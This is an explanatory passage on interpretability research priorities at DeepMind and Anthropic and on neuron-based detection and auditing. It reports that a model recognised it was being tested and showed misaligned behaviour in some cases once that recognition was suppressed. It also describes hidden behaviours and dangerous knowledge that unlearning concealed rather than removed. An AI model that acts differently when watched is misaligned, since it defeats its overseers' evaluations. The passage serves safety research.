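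The DeepMind team cites an example from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model showed no misaligned behaviour, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They found this without needing to understand the rest of the network. The DeepMind team doesn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time. Critics of the change reply that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity and have uses nobody could have predicted.

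Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In the year before that, the team turned towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. The team also continues basic research, including how to describe models at levels other than their smallest components.

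Partial explanations are already useful for some of these purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in open models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model.

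Shone and Dunlap also studied methods meant to make a model forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and examining neurons helped show how. Finding one way to bring the knowledge back is enough to prove that it is still there, but a partial account of the model can't prove that it is gone, because that would require ruling out every way the model could recover it.
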